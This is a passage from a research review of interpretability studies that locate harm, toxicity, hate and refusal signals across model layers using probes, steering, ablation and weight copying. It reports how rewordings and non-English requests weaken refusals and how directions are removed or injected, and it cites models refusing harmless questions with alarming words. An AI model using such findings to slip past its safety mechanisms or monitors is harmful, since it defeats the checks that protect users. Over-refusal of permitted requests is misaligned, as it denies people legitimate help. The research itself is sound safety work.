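None of these studies measures the layer at which a model recognises a particular politician or extremist group from the name alone. Scores for the Heritage Foundation and the ACLU come from whole prompts at one layer, and the earlier website test covered only adult sites, with features from two layers. Extrapolating from the known-entity features for athletes, films, cities and songs, one might expect a small model to recognise such names about a third of the way through its layers, and their attributes to reach the end of the prompt about 70% of the way through.

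The names of extremist groups pose an extra problem because they often contain words that suggest extremism. A probe could flag "Red Army Faction" because of "Red", "Army" and "Faction", even if the model doesn't recognise the group. A better dataset would include harmless organisations with similar names, such as the Salvation Army, and invented groups with plausible names. Probing static word vectors for the same names would show how much of the result comes from the words alone.

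It would also help to test the model on a few facts about each group first, as Ferrando and colleagues did for athletes and films. If a probe gives high scores to groups for which the model gets all of these facts wrong, it is probably responding to the wording of their names, and it will miss an extremist group with a bland name.

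## Violence, toxicity and other harmful content

Some harmful texts contain words that make the harm obvious, such as a slur or the name of a weapon. Others describe something terrible in ordinary words, so the reader has to infer what happened. In the small open models researchers have tested, probes can detect the first kind from the first few layers. The little evidence on the second kind suggests that detecting it takes more layers. Either kind of text can be a news report or a story as well as a request for help.

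### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each kind, they took 10 harmful prompts from the CategoricalHarmfulQA dataset and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They fitted a logistic regression to the attention output at all tokens, layer by layer, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct.

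They also checked whether each kind of harm lies along a single direction. They removed the first probe's direction $w$ from every activation $x$,

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w,$$

and trained a second probe on what remained.

| Model | Probe | Mean accuracy | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | First | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 (outside layer 2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Second | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.91 (outside layer 2) |
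| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | First | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | Second | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The first probes have almost flat layer curves, apart from an unexplained dip at layer 2 in Llama. Results barely varied between categories, so the curve for weapons looks much like the one for employment scams. The curves are high from the start, which suggests that the probes rely on vocabulary. Abdelwahab and colleagues could similarly detect ambition from averaged word embeddings alone.

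The accuracies are less impressive than they look. In Qwen, all of the second probes were more than 84% accurate, yet at least one had an AUC of 0.35, which is worse than chance. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless tokens in the test set, 84% accuracy would require an AUC of at least 0.68. Both figures can be right only if at least three quarters of the test tokens belong to one class, so a probe could score well by nearly always choosing that class. The AUCs don't have this problem, but with 20 prompts per probe, a 10% test set is either two prompts or some tokens from prompts that the probe also trained on.

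Tests on new data showed the differences between layers more clearly. Shah and colleagues ran the probes on 100 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school maths problems, and counted a text as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. In Llama, the probes detected harmful prompts best at intermediate layers and missed many more near both ends of the model. The five best layers were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24, at relative depths of 0.34 to 0.75. Mean accuracy on the new data was only 0.65, and in Qwen the results for harmful prompts were worse and varied greatly from layer to layer.

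Maths problems are also easy to classify as harmless, since they rarely mention weapons or crime. Shah and colleagues found that the probes occasionally gave high scores to suspicious words in harmless sentences. The word "weapon" scored 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening his "cooking weapons", and "threat" scored 0.85 in a forecast of thunderstorms.

### What the probes have in common

To measure how much the 55 probes overlap, Shah and colleagues stacked their weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$. The square of each one is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one main direction, up to a constant. The effective rank is the number of main directions needed to reach a proportion $\tau$ of the total:

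$$K = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55}\sigma_k^2} \geq \tau\right\}$$

For $\tau = 0.95$, $K$ was 1 at every layer of Llama except the second to last. If the weight vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine similarity between two probes is therefore about 0.95, so the probes for weapons and for tax fraud are nearly identical.

Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a low-rank subspace with one dominant direction. However, every probe compares harmful prompts with Alpaca prompts, so any general difference between the two datasets, such as length or phrasing, affects all 55 weight vectors. The probes' highest-scoring words suggest that this happened. The top ten lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The remaining word is "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware"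 for data theft.

The small differences between the probes don't follow the dataset's categories. Shah and colleagues clustered the probes' weight vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader groupings of the 55 kinds of harm. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072.

The second probes are evidence against a single harmfulness direction in the model. Their mean AUC in Llama was 0.96 after the first direction was removed, so other directions also carried plenty of linearly readable information. The rank of 1 is a property of the 55 classifiers, and the model may well represent different harms differently. Training probes to distinguish one kind of harm from another, such as weapons from scams, would remove the shared comparison with Alpaca and show how much category information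 each layer contains.

It's also doubtful that the model depends on these directions. Removing all 55 at the five best layers of Llama changed the share of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to 91%. If the model needed them to recognise harm, one would expect fewer safe answers. But later layers could have restored the information, and a change of two answers is too small to interpret.

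### How a late probe can read early vocabulary

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a toxicity probe's score back to the features that produce it. They used ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with detoxified versions, and took the difference of means at the last token as the probe's direction. In Gemma-2-2B they studied the probe at layer 22 of 26, where its accuracy was 90%.

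For the tracing, they replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, this network has a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once, but it learns to predict what the MLPs add to the stream. Its prediction for the MLP output at layer $l$ is

$$\hat{m}_l = b_l + \sum_{j \leq l} W_{j \to l}\, z_j,$$

where $z_j$ contains the features that fire on the input to the MLP at layer $j$, and $W_{j \to l}$ turns them into a contribution at layer $l$. With the attention patterns and normalisation held fixed, every path from a feature to the probe is linear. The probe's score then splits into contributions from individual features. Earlier work used such graphs to explain why a model predicts a particular next word, and Palit and colleagues explain the probe's score instead.

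Two features from layer 0 accounted for most of the signal. Judging by the texts that activate them, one responds to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. Each appeared in the graphs for about half of 100 prompts. Palit and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the probe's score from the features in each graph, and the predicted score changed by more than 17 points when either feature was present. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10.

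Consider the sentence "Only an idiot would support this proposal". A late toxicity probe could come to flag it as follows:

1. At "idiot", the MLP of layer 0 responds to the word and writes to the stream at that token.
2. Attention heads in later layers copy this information to later tokens, including "proposal".
3. The information stays in the stream at "proposal", and MLPs on the way may add to it.
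4. At layer 22, the probe reads the last token and gives a high score.

The probe is 85% of the way through the model, but its score may depend mostly on whether the sentence contains a particular insulting word. It would presumably also flag a polite moderation report that quotes that word.

A feature from layer 0 fires on the input to the first MLP, but the formula allows it to contribute at any later layer. The result therefore shows that the relevant information is available at layer 0, though it doesn't show that layer 0 writes all of it to the residual stream.

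The evidence for the two features is also correlational. In the causal test, Palit and colleagues removed about 190 features together that mattered for the probe but not for the predicted next word. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted next word never changed. The same test in Llama-3.2-1B, at layer 14 of 16, also lowered the score without changing any predicted next word. Removing only the two layer-0 features would show how much the probe depends on them.

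The feature names may be inaccurate as well. The supposed slur feature also appeared in the graphs of 87 of 100 prompts from film reviews, and it fired almost equally strongly on positive and negative ones. Few film reviews contain slurs, so the feature may respond to something broader, such as emotional or opinionated wording, which is common in toxic sentences too.

Palit and colleagues argue that the paired sentences force the probe to detect an intent to harm, because both versions have the same topic. But a polite version of an insult differs from the original mainly in its offensive words, so a probe can do well by learning those words, and the two features suggest that this one did. For the sentiment of film reviews, which often depends on negation or metaphor, the same kind of regression explained at most 23% of the variance in the probe's score.

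The choice of layer 22 may be weak evidence of where toxicity arises. Palit and colleagues chose it because the average score of toxic sentences rose most steeply there, which they take as a sign that the model is actively building the concept. They note that high accuracy alone could come from information written many layers earlier, and toxicity was readable from early layers in both models. But the score is a projection onto a vector of fixed length, so it also tends to rise when the norm of the residual stream grows. Dividing the gap between the class means by the spread within each class would correct for that growth.

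### Explicit and implied hate

Hate speech offers a more direct comparison, because some datasets contain open abuse and others contain posts that only imply it. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) compared two datasets of each kind in BERT-base and OPT-125M, two older models with 12 layers. They fine-tuned each model to detect hate in each dataset, then averaged the activations of hateful and harmless training posts separately at every layer. They classified each new post by which average its activation was more similar to, and stopped processing it at the first layer where the difference between the two similarities exceeded a threshold.

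If implied hate needs more processing, posts that imply it should leave later. These are the average exit layers:

| Dataset | Type of hate | BERT-base | OPT-125M |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Explicit | 9.75 | 9.47 |
| OLID | Explicit | 10.71 | 8.85 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Implied | 10.50 | 8.53 |
| SBIC | Implied | 10.48 | 10.15 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that detecting implied hate requires more layers, but the average exit layers don't really support this. BERT exited latest on a dataset of explicit hate, and OPT exited earliest on one of implied hate. The method also makes the averages similar, since it sets each dataset's threshold to skip about 20% of the layers.

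The spread of exits in OPT is somewhat better evidence. With thresholds that saved about the same amount of computation, most SBIC posts exited at layers 9 to 12, while a substantial share of HateXplain posts exited earlier. This fits the idea that a slur lets the model classify some posts in earlier layers. However, the comparison covers only two datasets in a very small model, and fine-tuning had adapted its layers to this exact task.

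Training on one kind of hate can transfer badly to another. The Implicit Hate Corpus includes incitement that contains no slur, such as "White Alabama is counting on you". With models fine-tuned on other datasets, the method classified only 40 to 58% of such posts correctly, even though it used the last layer and class averages from the corpus itself.

A model can also encode information about implied hate that its output doesn't reflect. Llama-Guard-3-1B is a small model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. On SBIC, its own labels achieved an F1 score of 0.52, while classifying posts by comparing their last-layer representations with the class averages achieved 0.70. Some of this gap may arise because a post can meet the dataset's definition of hate without violating the safety policy the model learned.

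### Violence without violent words

None of these experiments covers a violent act that the reader has to infer from a scene. The closest is a trafficking request that Weng and colleagues traced through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Features for single words appeared first, and features for the whole scene appeared by layer 17 of 36.

A proper test would vary the words and the events independently:

| | Violence occurs | No violence occurs |
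|---|---|---|
| **Violent words** | The burglar shot the guard. | She shot the film in a week, and the critics killed it. |
| **Ordinary words** | He held the man under the water until the splashing stopped. | He held the towel by the water until the splashing stopped. |

A researcher could train a probe at each layer on ordinary violent and harmless texts, then compute its AUC, here the share of comparisons in which it scores a drowning scene above a sentence about film critics. A probe that relies on violent words would usually score the sentence about critics higher, giving an AUC below 0.5, while one that relies on the events described would have an AUC above 0.5. The layer where the AUC rises past 0.5 is where the events begin to affect the probe's scores more than the words do.

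The crossing could come later than the first layer at which a probe can detect the scene, because a probe trained on ordinary texts will rely on violent words for as long as they improve its predictions. A second probe, trained only on pairs like those in the bottom row, would find that earlier layer. Both probes should take their input from the full stop at the end of each sentence. The test would need several hundred sentences of each type, with no scenario appearing in both the training and test sets.

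### Political frames in family stories

A frame is a mental structure that shapes how people interpret a subject. The linguist George Lakoff described two frames that influence political views: the strict father, who enforces discipline, and the nurturing parent, who protects and encourages. A story can evoke either one without naming it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) looked for both frames in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

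First they used causal tracing to find where in the model information about a frame matters. They gave the model a prompt about how misbehaviour is met in the "strict father" frame, which it completes with "punishment". They then replaced the frame's name with random noise, so that the model no longer gave that answer, and restored the original activation at one token and one layer at a time. The answer came back when they restored early layers at the last token of the frame's name, or later layers at the last token of the prompt.

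They next trained probes on the last token of stories at layer 17 of 32, near the start of this second region. Each probe compared about 39 stories that evoke one frame with about 39 that evoke neither, and could use only one or five of the activation's 4,096 entries.

| Frame | F1, five entries | F1, one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Strict father | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Nurturing parent | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Asghari and Nenno removed the words "strict" and "nurturing" from the stories, so the probes can't be detecting the frames' names. The probes could still rely on other words, as the researchers acknowledge. Every strict-father story contained "father", and "discipline" occurred 22 times, while "children", "love" and "care" were common in the nurturing-parent stories. The comparison stories evoked other frames, such as humans controlling nature, and many presumably had no parents in them, so a probe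 could do well just by detecting stories about families. Training a probe to separate strict-father stories from nurturing-parent stories would be a harder test, because both are about families.

The 8-billion-parameter model itself seems to have recognised parenting more reliably than the style of parenting. When Asghari and Nenno asked it how strongly 16 strict-father stories evoked each frame, it rated 14 of them at least 80% for "strict father" and 13 at least 80% for "nurturing parent". Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated only 5 that highly for "nurturing parent". Some stories do evoke both frames, and the researchers left overlapping ones out of the probing data.

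The test sets had only about 16 stories each, so a single story can change the F1 score by several points. The causal trace also used a prompt that names the frame, much like asking for a fact about a politician, while the probe had to recognise a frame that the story only implies. The trace is therefore weak evidence that layer 17 is the right place to look for implied frames. Without probes at other layers, we don't know whether implied frames can be read from earlier ones.

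### Production models

The layer-by-layer results for harmful content come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) reported features for dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model, but only at one middle layer. Such content was therefore readable halfway through the model, but it might have been readable much earlier.

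*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fear or anger can accompany violence in a text, but a calm description of a killing may contain neither, so a layer that is good for detecting emotions may not be good for detecting violence.

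## Recognising a harmful request and producing a refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a chat model has to recognise that the request is harmful and make words like "I can't" more likely than the first words of an answer. Either step can happen without the other. A model may refuse a harmless question because it contains the word "kill", or answer a harmful request that a probe on its activations correctly flags. If a probe is trained only on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, it may learn to detect either harmfulness or the coming refusal. A finding that the model recognises harm at layer 12 might then mean only that it is already preparing to refuse at that layer.

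### Safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an influential early answer about depth by using the angles between activations. They put every request into the same template, which ends with a fixed heading for the response. The last token and its vector entering the first layer are therefore the same for all requests. Any later difference in that vector must come from the request, through attention.

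They recorded this token's vector at every layer for 100 ordinary and 100 malicious requests. They then drew random pairs and compared two kinds of angle:

$$g_l = \text{mean}\big[\angle(n_l, m_l) - \angle(n_l, n'_l)\big]$$

Here $n_l$ and $n'_l$ are the vectors for two ordinary requests at layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the vector for a malicious one. If the gap $g_l$ is zero, a malicious request differs from an ordinary one no more than two ordinary requests differ from each other.

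In the aligned versions of four models (Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B), the gap was almost zero in the first layers, widened in the middle layers and then levelled off. The base versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed no noticeable gap at any layer, and Phi-3-mini has no public base version. Li and colleagues concluded that alignment training creates a band of "safety layers" that recognise malicious requests.

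They then changed the layers to see whether behaviour followed. Multiplying the weights of layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 strengthens what these layers contribute. The number of malicious requests that the model was inclined to answer fell from 29 to 9, out of 520. Scaling layers 6 to 12 also gave 9, so this count couldn't determine where the band begins. For finer boundaries, they counted how many of 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs the model refused. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat, with a factor of 1.15:

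| Layers scaled | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|
| None | 169 |
| 8–14 | 263 |
| 7–14 | 268 |
| 6–14 | 297 |
| 5–14 | 189 |
| 4–14 | 202 |

The count is highest for layers 6 to 14, so Li and colleagues took these to be the safety layers of this model. For Phi-3, they settled on layers 11 to 15. Both models have 32 layers, so the two bands lie between about 19% and 47% of the way through the network.

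The scaling experiments show that these layers influence how readily the model refuses, but they are poor evidence that the layers recognise harm. A model that had become better at recognising harm would refuse fewer harmless questions, and this one refused many more. The sharp drop of 108 refusals when layer 5 is added is also puzzling. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to the added layer having little to do with safety and diluting the others, but an irrelevant layer should leave the number of refusals roughly unchanged. Amplifying layer 5 presumably changes the input to every later layer. If so, the edge of the band reflects how layers interact as much as what each one does.

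### Why trained probes find harmfulness earlier

Early layers seem to recognise at least some malicious content. Shah and colleagues' probes for 55 kinds of harm had high AUCs in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Palit and colleagues traced a late toxicity score back to features at layer 0. Li and colleagues, however, take the flat start of the gap curve as a sign that early layers don't recognise malicious content at all.

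The conflict arises partly from the choice of token. Shah and colleagues probe all the tokens of a request, so their probe can use a word such as "bomb" from the embedding onwards. A probe on the embedding of the final template token would be exactly at chance, because that token is the same for every request.

The other reason is that an angle depends on the whole vector, while a probe can pick out a small part of it. Suppose that every vector at some layer contains a shared part of length 10, plus a part of length 3 that is specific to the request and at right angles to everything else. Two ordinary requests are then 23.4° apart. If malicious requests also have a harmfulness part of length 1, an ordinary and a malicious request are 24.0° apart, and the difference of 0.6° would hardly show on a plot. But if the amount of harmfulness has a standard deviation of only 0.2 within each group,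 the groups are five standard deviations apart, and a linear probe separates them almost perfectly. If later layers increase the harmfulness part to length 5, the difference in angle grows to 10.7°, while the probe's accuracy barely changes because it was already near its maximum.

The choice of token can't fully explain the conflict. The more recent *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind Safe-SAIL) fitted probes at the end of the prompt in 18 base models and their aligned versions. Harmful and harmless requests still became easier to separate mainly in early layers. Harmfulness was also clearly readable in the base models, and alignment training did not systematically improve this. Li and colleagues' base models therefore probably lacked an angle gap because harmfulness was a small part of the vector, not because it was absent.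 Plotting the angle gap and a probe's AUC for the same model and token would show how much of the conflict comes from the measurement method.

Alignment training seems to greatly widen a gap between the model's internal representations of ordinary and malicious requests at the end of the prompt. The gap alone can't show whether the model is representing harmfulness or its coming refusal.

### Harmfulness at the request, refusal at the template

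To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money", although a strangle is an ordinary trading strategy. It also refused to help someone "sever" their employment with a company.

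They read two tokens: the last token of the request itself and the last of the fixed template tokens after it. At each layer and token, they averaged the vectors of refused harmful requests and those of answered harmless requests. A new request with vector $h$ then gets the score

$$s_l(h) = \cos(h, \mu_l^{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_l^{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

which is positive if $h$ is more similar to the first average. The mismatched requests fell on opposite sides at the two tokens:

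| Request | Last token of the request | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Nearer to refused harmful | Nearer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Nearer to answered harmless | Nearer to refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request group requests by harmfulness, while those at a template token a few tokens later group them by whether the model refuses them. Grouping by harmfulness appeared in most layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. Grouping by refusal began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues examined the template tokens because the models refused harmful requests less reliably without them.

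The finding about refusal is better supported than the one about harmfulness because of where the requests came from. The refused harmless requests were from XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words, and the average for answered harmless requests also included XSTest questions. Some collections also supplied both answered and refused harmful requests. At the last token of a request, especially in early layers, the score might partly reflect differences in how the collections phrase or punctuate their requests. These differences can't explain the result at the template token, where the mismatched requests were nearer to the average from the other collections.

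Steering gives better evidence that the first direction concerns harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last request token. They computed a refusal direction in the same way from refused and answered requests, at the template token. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of requests, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it refused 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

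A further test appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes the model classify a request as harmful should therefore produce "Certainly", even though it produces refusals without the question. On harmless requests in Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The other models gave similar results.

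This test is clever because the two explanations predict opposite words. But "No" is itself a word of refusal, so the refusal direction may push towards it regardless of how the model judges harm. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement than that the refusal direction leaves it unchanged.

The harmfulness direction also contains more information about the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. Shah and colleagues' 55 nearly identical probes look more like the refusal directions, although the probes' similarity could also come from their shared comparison with Alpaca. The last request token seems the more promising place for a monitor meant to distinguish weapons from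 scams.

The separation between recognising harm and refusing helps explain some failures of aligned models. Some prompts that Llama 2 failed to refuse still scored high on harmfulness, while certain persuasive rewordings lowered the harmfulness score as well as the refusal score. Zhao and colleagues average both scores over all layers and say they did not study what individual layers contribute. Their steering effects peak at layers 9 and 11, within the band of layers 7 to 12 that Li and colleagues scaled in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This suggests that later computation still depends on signals present about a third of the way through the model, though it doesn't show that layers 9 and 11 produce them.

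### Attention brings in harmfulness, MLPs write refusal

Weng, He and colleagues measured reading and writing separately in their 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which have between 1 and 27 billion parameters. For harmfulness, they fitted probes to the attention output and the MLP output of each layer, and to the residual stream before and after each was added. For refusal, they converted the stream into scores $z$ for possible next words, using the final normalisation and the unembedding even at intermediate layers, and compared refusal words $R$ with compliance words $C$:

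$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

An MLP's contribution to refusal is the change in this score when the MLP adds its output. Suppose the refusal words have a total probability of 0.3 before the MLP and the compliance words 0.1, for a score of log 3, or 1.1. If the probabilities after the MLP are 0.6 and 0.05, the score is log 12, or 2.5, so the MLP contributes 1.4. If it contributes 0.2 on harmless requests, the harm-selective part is 1.2.

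Averaged over layers, probes detected harmfulness better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models. Adding attention outputs to the residual stream made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate, mostly in early layers, while adding MLP outputs made almost no difference. In all 18 aligned models, MLPs contributed more than attention to the refusal signal selective for harmful requests, and the largest contributions came near the end of the network.

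The first half of this result partly follows from the architecture, because in the aligned models only attention can bring information about the request to the template token that the probes read. The MLPs' small contribution is more surprising, since they could have made a nonlinear encoding of harmfulness linearly readable. The attention outputs seem to encode it linearly already.

The layer at which a model appears to start producing a refusal also depends on the method used to measure it. The unembedding is trained to work on the last layer's output, so when applied to earlier layers it can miss a contribution that leads to refusal only after later layers have transformed it. The resulting score shows where the residual stream begins to favour the words of a refusal, but the cause may lie in an earlier layer. Comparing base and aligned models reduces this problem, because the same bias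 affects both.

In that comparison, net refusal writing by MLPs increased in all 18 pairs. The median share of positive MLP writing that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. However, the aligned models received their chat template and the base models did not. Weng, He and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement in six pairs, with the same plain text and the same token for both versions:

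| Model | Net MLP writing, base → aligned | Share in the last quarter, base → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

On plain text, the MLPs still wrote more refusal after alignment in all six pairs, but the share written in the last layers rose in only two. In Llama 3.1 8B, the layer with the strongest writing even moved earlier, from a relative depth of 0.74 to 0.58. The evidence that alignment strengthens the writing of refusals by MLPs is therefore solid. The shift to the last layers holds for models in their usual chat format and may not hold outside it.

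Reading harmfulness from attention and refusal from MLPs doesn't show that one leads to the other, so the researchers tested this by running each model on harmless requests while replacing several attention outputs at the end of the prompt with those from matched harmful requests. Qwen3-8B then refused 39 of 100 harmless requests, up from 11, and Gemma 4 12B refused 58, up from 14. When the researchers also restored the original outputs of selected later MLPs, refusals fell to 14 and 16, so the effect of the attention outputs passed largely through those MLPs. Llama 3.1 8B showed a weaker version of the pattern, with refusals rising from 11 to 24 and falling to 14 when the MLP outputs were restored.

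A control experiment on new requests compared restoring MLP outputs with restoring attention outputs at the same later layers. Restoring MLP outputs removed 27% of the shift in the refusal score in Llama 3.1 8B, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma 4 12B. Restoring attention outputs removed 19% of the shift in Gemma but increased it in Llama and Qwen. The exact choice of layers mattered less in some models. In Gemma, restoring a random set of later MLPs worked nearly as well as restoring the selected ones.

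This control replaced attention outputs in layers 10 to 17 of Llama 3.1 8B and 16 to 19 of Qwen3-8B, roughly the middle of each model. It did not replace outputs from the very early attention layers, where harmfulness first becomes readable. The experiment supports a route from middle attention layers to later MLPs, but it does not show how much the first traces of harmfulness matter for the refusal.

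When a model reasons before it answers, recognising harm and producing a refusal are also separated in time. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, though less well in the middle. MLPs contributed little to refusal until the token just before the visible answer, where their median contribution jumped to 16.8. A refusal probe applied in the middle of the reasoning could therefore miss an upcoming refusal.

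### Moving aligned weights into base models

Activations show what a model does with a particular text. Comparing weights shows which parts of the model alignment training had to change. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from an aligned model into a matching model without safety training and counted how many refusals came with them. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which have 28 layers. The other was a safety-tuned Llama and the 32-layer base model Llama-3.1-8B. They tested only on harmful requests that the aligned model refused and its partner answered:

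| Weights copied | RealSafe pair, refusals of 100 | Llama pair, refusals of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 61 | 21 |
| All attention parts | 8 | 5 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 18 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 0 |
| MLPs of layers 8–11 | 13 | 2 |

The Llama results in the table come from TwinPrompt, one of three test sets. On all three sets and in both model pairs, copying the aligned model's MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying its attention weights. This agrees with the finding that MLPs produce refusals, although the comparison somewhat favours MLPs, which have about four times as many weights as the attention parts in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying the MLPs also carried over mistaken refusals. In the RealSafe pair, the model with all the aligned MLPs refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, which were chosen because the aligned model refused them and its partner did not.

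Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers to find the important depths. They added one block at a time, each time choosing the one that added the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and test set. The paper calls this a mid-network concentration, though the block lies in or very close to the second quarter of the model.

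The block won all six searches, but by tiny margins. In four searches, it beat the runner-up by one request out of 30. In the other two, it tied on refusals and won on the number of other safe answers. A larger test on the RealSafe pair gave 13 refusals out of 100 for layers 8 to 11 and 11 for layers 20 to 23. The block may well be slightly more useful than the others, but most of the refusals need several blocks working together.

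The blocks' effects don't add up either. In the larger test, six blocks produced 64 refusals and all seven produced 61. An aligned block may depend on inputs that only other aligned layers provide, so a block that restores few refusals by itself could still be essential in the aligned model.

The two pairs also differ in which half of the layers restored more refusals. In the Llama pair, the aligned first half was enough to produce 18 refusals, even though the second half came unchanged from the base model. The base model's later layers can therefore produce a refusal if they receive the right signal. Li and colleagues found a complementary result when they moved the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its base model, which then answered questions better but still didn't refuse malicious ones. In the RealSafe pair, by contrast, the second half restored more refusals than the first.

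The results for the two pairs may differ partly because the models were trained differently. RealSafe differs from its partner mainly by training on about 15,000 safety examples. The safety-tuned Llama appears to derive from the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, so much of the difference between its weights and the base model's comes from training unrelated to safety. The depth of the changes therefore seems to depend on the model and its training, and the results for either pair are not enough to conclude that refusal is in layers 8 to 11.

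These results are compatible with late layers writing the refusal. Suppose aligned MLPs in layer 10 add a signal that unchanged layers near the end turn into "I can't". The refusal score would then identify the last layers, while copying weights would identify layer 10.

### One harm signal in six languages

Models often refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in another language. They might fail to detect harm in that language, or detect it but fail to refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examines this in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many small networks called experts replace the single MLP in 18 of the 19 layers, and each token passes through only a few of them.

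The researchers translated pairs of harmful and harmless requests into six languages and trained probes to identify the language. Accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, fell to 40% at layer 11 and rose to 96% by layer 18, the last layer. Chance accuracy is 17%, so the middle layers weaken the language signal without removing it.

Harm becomes linearly readable in the same middle layers. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan defined the harm direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. At layer 11, these directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. By this measure, the model represents harm in nearly the same way in all six languages.

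The harm signal differs across languages more in strength than in direction. The English difference vector has a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the other languages, and probes for harm were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm. That seems right if it means the model has a harm signal in every language. But a weaker signal could still be too weak to trigger a refusal in the later layers, so uneven detection may contribute to uneven refusal.

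They computed a separate refusal direction from refused and answered requests, at the point where the model gives its verdict. It was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Its length rose from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Some of this increase presumably occurs because vectors in the residual stream also grow, and they are unusually long at layer 18. The harm and refusal directions also come from different tokens, so they could differ for the reason Zhao and colleagues found.

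**What happens to an injected harm signal.** Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass through the model and followed the log-probability of a refusal token, again by applying the unembedding at intermediate layers:

| Layer | Without injection | With injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
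| 18 | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

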